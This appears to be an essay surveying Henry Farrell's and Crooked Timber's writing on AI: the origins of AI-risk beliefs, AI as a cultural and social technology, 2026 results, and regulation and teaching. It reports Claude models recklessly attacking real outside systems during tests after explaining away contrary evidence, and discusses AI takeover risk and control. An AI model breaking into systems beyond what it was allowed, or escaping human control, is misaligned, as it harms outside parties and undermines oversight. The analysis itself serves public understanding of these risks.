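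The review is kinder to its subjects than the OpenAI post was. Farrell agreed with Becker that these visions of the future are "not inherently stupid", and suggested that without them perhaps nobody would have paid for the first breakthroughs. He compared them to the Calvinists' fear of damnation, which the sociologist Max Weber argued made Calvinists work hard and save, and so helped to create modern capitalism. On this view, an irrational belief can have lasting results, though they don't make it true. Farrell wasn't sure that the comparison held.

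Farrell now also had a better explanation of how these ideas spread. He cited Ahmed's study and pointed out that AI companies have a near monopoly on data about what the newest models can do. He also concluded from off-the-record conversations with people in Washington that prominent members of the Biden administration expected something like the Singularity soon, and that this was their main reason for denying China the most advanced chips. If that is right, it is the most important effect of these ideas that anyone on the blog has described. But readers can't check private conversations, and a government might restrict chips for ordinary military reasons.

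Farrell himself doubted that current methods would produce self-improving AGI "anytime soon", and he instead describes AI as a technology for organising human knowledge. In October 2026 he reposted the review in his newsletter because he was too busy with talks to write something new (Farrell, 2026, *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*). By then his doubt needed more defence than it had in 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Proving theorems takes the kind of difficult reasoning that AI research also needs, though it isn't the same as self-improvement.

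### Does it matter where a belief comes from?

The best challenge to Farrell's OpenAI post came from a commenter signing as Z. The basic worry about "something smarter than us, that doesn't want what we want" seemed plausible to Z, whoever had thought of it first. Z asked Farrell to justify his attitude to the risk separately from his attitude to the people who talk about it. Farrell didn't answer in the thread.

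Rejecting a belief just because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he worked out the structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its tail, and benzene does have a ring structure. Farrell mostly avoids the fallacy, since his main subject is the influence of these ideas, and he says only that it is "unclear" whether they tell us much about existing AI. But a comparison with Scientology encourages readers to dismiss the risk without hearing the argument for it.

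A belief's origins do matter when the evidence for it is how many experts hold it. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 computer scientists think AI could wipe out humanity. If 50 of them take jobs in AI safety, and only 10 of the other 900 do, five out of six people in the field will be worried. That consensus would mostly reflect who wanted the job, and it would be much the same if AI were harmless. Ahmed's account of how the field recruits is a good reason to discount this sort of consensus, but not to discount an argument that outsiders can check for themselves.

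The fear of AI also has older and more respectable origins than Farrell's history suggests. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Vinge drew heavily on the mathematician I. J. Good, who had described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned of "the dominance of the machine". When Krueger looked for experts in the 2010s, he found that the subject was taboo and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. Jobs and grants therefore can't explain why anyone held the belief then, though they may help to explain why many people hold it now.

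Other commenters did try to answer Z. Alex SL argued that a very intelligent person can still lose a fight, that somebody will know where the plug is, and that an AI can't invent a deadly virus just by thinking, because biology takes months or years of experiments. These are reasonable objections to the idea that an AI could kill everyone overnight, but they are weaker against an AI that has plenty of time and people willing to run experiments for it.

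MisterMr thought the worry was confused, because an AI can't want anything. SusanC replied that a language model can play a character who wants things, and that if the model has access to the internet, the character's wants may affect the real world.

### The evidence of 2026

Three years later, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) provided some evidence on this point. It described four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that some of them had explained away strong evidence to the contrary, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks.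 Its tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

These incidents are a problem for MisterMr's argument. Whether or not Claude wants anything in the human sense, it did real harm in pursuit of a goal, and its developers hadn't intended that harm. The incidents are also hard to dismiss as theology, because they are things existing systems did.

But these incidents are very different from a machine turning on humanity. The models were doing their assigned exercises, and Anthropic found no sign that they had goals of their own, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. They were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. Nobody had to struggle with a model to unplug it, so the incidents don't show whether Alex SL was right about that.

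Christiano thinks the danger is much closer than that. In a Toronto lecture in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* for Forbes Australia. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his view that many people would be "reasonably likely" to die during the transition or soon after.

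Christiano is well placed to judge because he helped to develop the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He has also changed his mind. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people could make it safe. But he has been a leading figure for years in the community that Ahmed studied, so he isn't an independent witness against her. Hinton, who spoke at the same event, is a better witness because he spent his career on neural networks and came to the worry late. Semafor also reports that he told the BBC that a 10% chance of humanity dying out was "a not unreasonable estimate".

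Neither of them can measure the risk. When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, he put the chance of disaster within a year at 4%, and warned that the number only expressed how worried he was. Two months later he told an interviewer it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Numbers that change this quickly are informed guesses, and a reader could reasonably trust them less than the evidence about what AI systems have done.

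In 2023 SusanC suggested that effective altruists had fallen for "Pascal's mugging", Yudkowsky's own term for letting a tiny chance of an enormous loss decide everything. That is a good objection to anyone who multiplies a one-in-a-billion risk by trillions of future people, but it doesn't apply to Christiano, because he guessed that the chance of losing control of the world within a year was 10%, which isn't tiny.

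## Henry Farrell's account of AI as a cultural and social technology

Henry Farrell thinks that large models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have more in common with libraries, markets and bureaucracies than with minds. He developed this view mostly outside Crooked Timber, with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. Their main statement of it is the 2025 Science article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. In May 2026 Farrell and Shalizi applied the idea to government in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Farrell has also explained it many times in his newsletter. In April 2024 Crooked Timber carried a notice of a talk on the idea.

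The idea was originally Gopnik's. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, she objects to thinking of AI systems as individual agents and calls them "cultural technologies", like print or Wikipedia. Farrell and Shalizi added the comparison with markets and bureaucracies in a June 2023 Economist essay, which Farrell lists in *Public Writing*. After Farrell spoke about the idea at Harvard, the economist Brad DeLong (2024), in *HenryFarrellBot*, described the talk as "a call for a research program" that did not yet have conclusions.

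### What makes a technology cultural or social

All technologies are cultural in a loose sense, because people teach each other how to use them. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs*, reserves the term "cultural technology" for those that change how knowledge passes between people, such as writing, printing and sound recording. Steam power is not a cultural technology by this definition, although it transformed society, and Wikipedia would be one even if it had hardly changed anything.

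Language models fit this definition because of how they are made. Developers adjust a model until it predicts well which word comes next in an enormous collection of text. To answer a question, the model produces one likely word after another. So when someone asks a chatbot for help with a job application, the result depends on thousands of letters that earlier applicants wrote and on workers' ratings of the model's answers during training. Farrell and colleagues describe this as a relationship between the applicant and all those people, although the applicant sees only a machine. Researchers with access to the model and its training text can partly trace which documents influenced an answer.

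Shalizi borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun to explain what a model can offer. Intelligence belongs to a person and dies with them, while intellect is a shared stock of methods that anyone can learn. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned to use it. Shalizi thinks large models have absorbed nearly all of our formulas and templates, and so can give people access to intellect.

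A social technology coordinates people by processing information about them. Farrell and Shalizi take this idea from Herbert Simon, a political scientist, economist and AI pioneer. Simon argued that the world is far more complex than people can handle, so they need institutions to simplify it. A market, for example, lets a baker decide how much flour to buy from its price, without knowing anything about the harvest. According to Farrell and colleagues, large models do something similar for written culture. Like a library catalogue, a model can help people find documents, but it can also reorganise their contents, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language.

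Simon once showed literally how close an organisation can be to a program. In January 1956, while he and Allen Newell were waiting for a computer, they wrote the steps of a theorem-proving program on cards and handed them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one step when called, and together they proved the theorems.

### The category error

Farrell and Shalizi think it is a category error to see large models as early versions of agents with their own motives. In Science, they and two coauthors describe an agent as something that perceives and acts on a changing world, revises its picture of that world as evidence comes in, and thinks up new goals. A large model only produces text or images that fit the patterns in its training data. They think this is why models make things up, and why more data and computing power won't turn them into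 agents. They accept that some other artificial system might become an agent, since human brains do these things.

Shalizi is blunter on his own blog, where he writes that language models don't reason or plan, and don't have even the kind of goals a thermostat has. He argues that telling a model to behave like an agent just makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. He thinks worrying about uncontrollable language models makes as much sense as having nightmares about paper card catalogues "going feral".

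Farrell and his colleagues explain this mistake by arguing that large systems are hard to think about, so people turn them into characters. People treat markets and states as if they had intentions, and the law treats companies as persons. Chatbots are especially easy to treat this way because they talk. This explains why someone might see an agent where there isn't one, but it would be equally true if some models were agents.

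### What a summary leaves out

Farrell's most useful idea is that all these technologies are lossy. A representation is lossy if it leaves out details that nobody can recover from what remains. Saving a photograph as a JPEG, for example, shrinks the file by discarding fine detail, and enlarging the picture won't bring that detail back.

Suppose a fungus ruins part of the wheat crop, and the price of wheat rises from $6 to $7 a bushel. A baker a thousand miles away buys less, which eases the shortage, but can't tell from the price whether a fungus, a drought or a speculator caused the increase.

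The government compensates farmers for their losses, using a form with boxes for drought, flood, hail and disease. Officials can count the ticks, learn that disease is the problem and pay people quickly. But they don't learn that this disease is new, because the form has no box for that.

Meanwhile, 2,000 farmers write to the agriculture ministry, and an official uses a language model to summarise the letters. The summary contains much more information than the price or the form does, including the farmers' worries about fuel, debt and crop disease. But only three letters describe strange orange spots on the leaves, and the summary may well leave them out. The official can ask the model about the spots, which nobody can do with a price, but only if the official already suspects there is something to ask about.

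Statistical models can lose rare information. Farrell and Shalizi point out that training a model to do well on average makes it better in common situations but worse in unusual ones. They quote the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who argued in 2024 that AI is good at finding broad patterns in public comments but poor at finding new information, which is much of the reason for asking the public.

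This doesn't show that people with unusual problems would be better off with a human official. Suppose a clerk decides 90% of ordinary benefit claims correctly and 70% of unusual ones, while a model gets 98% and 75% right. The model is worse at unusual claims than ordinary ones, but everyone has a better chance of a correct decision than with the clerk. There is a stronger reason to worry about every office using the same model. Different clerks make different mistakes, so a person wrongly turned away at one office may succeed at another, whereas a shared model may turn the same people away at every office.

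### Who pays for the simplification

Simplifications also affect who gets what. Farrell and Shalizi cite the historian William Cronon's example of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. This made trade much easier, but the owners of grain elevators, the huge storehouses where farmers sold their crop, could now profit from the gaps between grades.

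Suppose, with invented figures, that grain with up to 5% dirt counts as grade two and sells for $1 a bushel, while dirtier grain sells for 80 cents. An elevator owner pays one farmer $1 for a bushel with 1% dirt and another farmer 80 cents for a bushel with 8% dirt, then mixes them. Both bushels now have 4.5% dirt and sell for $1 each. The owner has made 20 cents, and the farmer with the cleaner grain has earned nothing for the extra quality that made it possible.

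Farmers felt that the grain elevator owners were stealing from them but found it hard to organise against a system that looked technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have the same trouble with AI, and perhaps worse, because not even a model's developers can say exactly what it ignores. Writers have a more visible complaint, about who profits from information. Farrell and colleagues note that the people who produce information and the people who distribute it have always fought over the proceeds, and a few companies now own systems that can process nearly all information at once.

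Much of the Knight essay is about people who want AI to replace bureaucracy. One of its authors asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US government, whether firing so many experts would harm national security. The person answered that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to get rid of most of those jobs anyway.

Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials do much more than carry out orders. The Work Projects Administration, an American jobs programme of the 1930s, had to help unemployed people immediately and stimulate the economy. Officials had to balance these aims, and no formula could determine how much of one was worth giving up for the other. This is a good argument against the view that AI will make politics unnecessary. But it doesn't show that AI can't do an official's job, because nobody can prove that a human official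 struck the right balance either.

Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI will simply strengthen whoever is in charge. Senior Chinese officials have judged provincial officials by economic statistics, so provincial officials learned to manipulate them. If senior officials start relying on AI-written reports, provincial officials can fill the files with documents meant to influence the model. Farrell and Shalizi's "hesitant bet" is that a bureaucracy using AI will be harder to control than its supporters hope or its critics fear.

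### Ted Underwood and the question of forecasts

Ted Underwood, who studies literature with computers, accepts the label "cultural technology" in *A more interesting upside of AI* but wonders why nobody finds it encouraging. He thinks most people who got excited about AI were hoping for an artificial mind, so they are disappointed to hear that it is more like writing. Underwood thinks they should be impressed. He cites with approval the linguist Christopher Manning's observation that language, rather than vastly greater intelligence, made humans so much more powerful than bonobos.

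Underwood hopes that models will let people map and edit culture. The image generator Midjourney lets users choose between pairs of pictures and turns their choices into a code for a visual style, which they can use like a new adjective. He imagines doing the same for ways of reasoning. He doesn't know whether current methods will lead to AGI and doesn't much care. His indifference is reasonable for someone asking what is interesting about AI, but a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe has to consider whether they will.

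In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, published in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell contrasts his account with two well-known forecasts. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI improves itself and may escape human control within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, like electricity. Farrell thinks both leave out most of the social upheaval, and that something like a Singularity has been under way since the Industrial Revolution.

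But Farrell offers no forecast of his own. He and Shalizi say that isn't their aim, and admit that a complex description is more likely to be accurate than a simple argument but often much less useful. This is an honest position, since nobody can foresee the effects of AI in detail, but it doesn't justify describing the idea that AGI will make institutions irrelevant as a "pious (or blasphemous) hope". Someone can think there is a 5% chance of that happening soon without hoping for it, and would need a reason to lower that estimate.

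### Can a social technology also act?

Something can meet the definition of a social technology and also act. An army is a bureaucracy that processes information and coordinates people, and it can invade a country. Farrell might answer that an army acts only because its soldiers do. But developers can now connect a language model to software that carries out its instructions, feeds back the results as new text, and repeats the process many times without anyone approving each step. The whole system then acts, even if the model only predicts text.

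Two results from autumn 2026 make Shalizi's version of the argument hard to defend. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (2026) published the proof, and a version that a computer can check line by line, alongside *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room a needle needs to turn. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

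In Programmable Mutter, Farrell had earlier summarised Gopnik as arguing that language models can imitate but can't innovate. No training text contained this proof, so that claim is false if a new proof of a famous conjecture counts as innovation. About a week later, the hosts' summary of an interview with Farrell in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026) still described AI as better suited to recombining existing knowledge than to open-ended discovery. But mathematicians also build new proofs largely out of known techniques, so recombination can produce discoveries.

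Simon's experiment with the cards suggests a better defence. His children helped prove theorems without understanding what they were doing, so a system can produce a proof without any part of it wanting one. The OpenAI proof is strong evidence that AI systems can reason, despite what Shalizi wrote in 2025, but it isn't evidence that they have goals of their own.

The other result, from the Remote Labor Index, is closer to ordinary work. The index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When it appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The model still fell short on nearly six projects in ten, and the clients chose what they wanted done. But a system that can turn a client's brief into finished work does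 much of what people usually mean by acting as an agent.

Farrell and his colleagues predicted only that scaling up the existing designs wouldn't produce agents. Newer systems also have a lot of extra training and software for taking actions, so the prediction may be technically correct. But anyone who used it in March 2025 to guess what AI would be doing by the end of 2026 would have been badly wrong.

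Farrell and Shalizi have since changed their account. *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (Shalizi and Farrell, 2026), an Economist essay that they republished in the newsletter, acknowledges that AI agents have solved major open problems in mathematics and hacked into other people's websites. They now compare AI to the songs of Homer that inspired Alexander the Great. *Agentic AI is myth set in motion* (Farrell, 2026) describes AI as a vast epic, full of practical knowledge, that can narrate itself and act out the story in the world. Farrell still denies that AI is an individual intelligence in the making.

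This account is better, but it gives up the comparison with the card catalogue, which can't act out anything. Whether an AI is an individual may matter a great deal for questions such as whether anyone can wrong it, but it matters much less for safety, because a character that a model plays can still do harm, as the commenter SusanC pointed out in 2023.

Farrell's advice on how to study AI mostly holds up despite these problems. *How should social science think about AI?* (Farrell, September 2026) criticises OpenAI's treatment of an outside mathematician. By Farrell's account, the company overtook the mathematician's work on a major problem by spending millions of dollars on computing in a few days, then offered collaboration and credit. Social scientists can usefully ask who gets credit and who can afford to compete, even if the model is brilliant at mathematics. Farrell also points out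 that the US government has cut funding for social science while OpenAI and Anthropic promise large sums for it. He worries that researchers will end up helping the companies make AI more acceptable to the public.

But Farrell and Shalizi also want to move the debate "decisively away" from whether AI will transform the human condition. That advice depends on whether they are right about what models are, and the results of 2026 have made it harder to accept. Social scientists can study how AI changes a benefits office while other people work out whether it could escape human control.

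### Speed limits and small classes

Two Crooked Timber posts from November 2026 also treat AI as a problem for institutions, without relying on a theory of what AI is. Quiggin (2026), in *The red flag (not that one)*, answers the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who compares resistance to AI with the British laws that once required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of motor vehicles. Quiggin points out that Parliament passed those laws because of steam-driven farm engines, which scared horses. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878, before Karl Benz built the first petrol car, and repealed the rest in 1896, when England had at most a few dozen cars.

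Britain abolished its speed limits for cars in 1931. In 1934, when barely 10% of households owned a car, cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70% of them pedestrians and cyclists. The next year the government introduced and enforced a 30 mph limit in built-up areas, and deaths fell by more than 10% in the first year. After decades of better roads, cars, training and medicine, fewer than 2,000 people a year now die on British roads, and deaths per kilometre travelled have fallen by around 99%. Quiggin concludes that governments can reduce the dangers of AI while keeping most of its benefits, and that they should listen to people harmed by technologies they didn't choose, rather than to investors like Andreessen.

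The history is a good answer to Andreessen, but the government acted only after thousands of deaths a year. Learning that way works for harms a country can count and survive, such as fraud or bad medical advice, but wouldn't work for an existential catastrophe, which Quiggin doesn't discuss. The commenter Alex SL added that speed limits never stopped people from rebuilding cities around the car, a harm that doesn't appear in the figures for road deaths.

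In *The essay isn't dead*, Lisa Herzog (2026) describes a teaching experiment. She set essays for a master's class in the history of ideas, gave feedback on each student's abstract, and planned a short conversation with everyone about the finished work. She received 22 essays and found no sign that AI had written any of them, though she allows that some students may have hidden it well. A commenter named oldster guessed that most of the students had used AI, and suggested an anonymous survey asking them how many of their classmates had.

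Herzog now fears that learning by talking things over in small groups will become a privilege, with small classes for a few students and AI tutors and multiple-choice tests for the rest. She no longer fears that this "social technique", which she says is probably as old as language, will disappear. She suggests taxing investment in AI, perhaps at 20%, to pay for teacher training, since teachers taught the people who wrote everything that language models learn from. She admits that her own class was small and unusually keen. Quiggin replied that Australian universities have minimum class sizes of 50 or more, and that the cost of marking had already made essays hard to set there.
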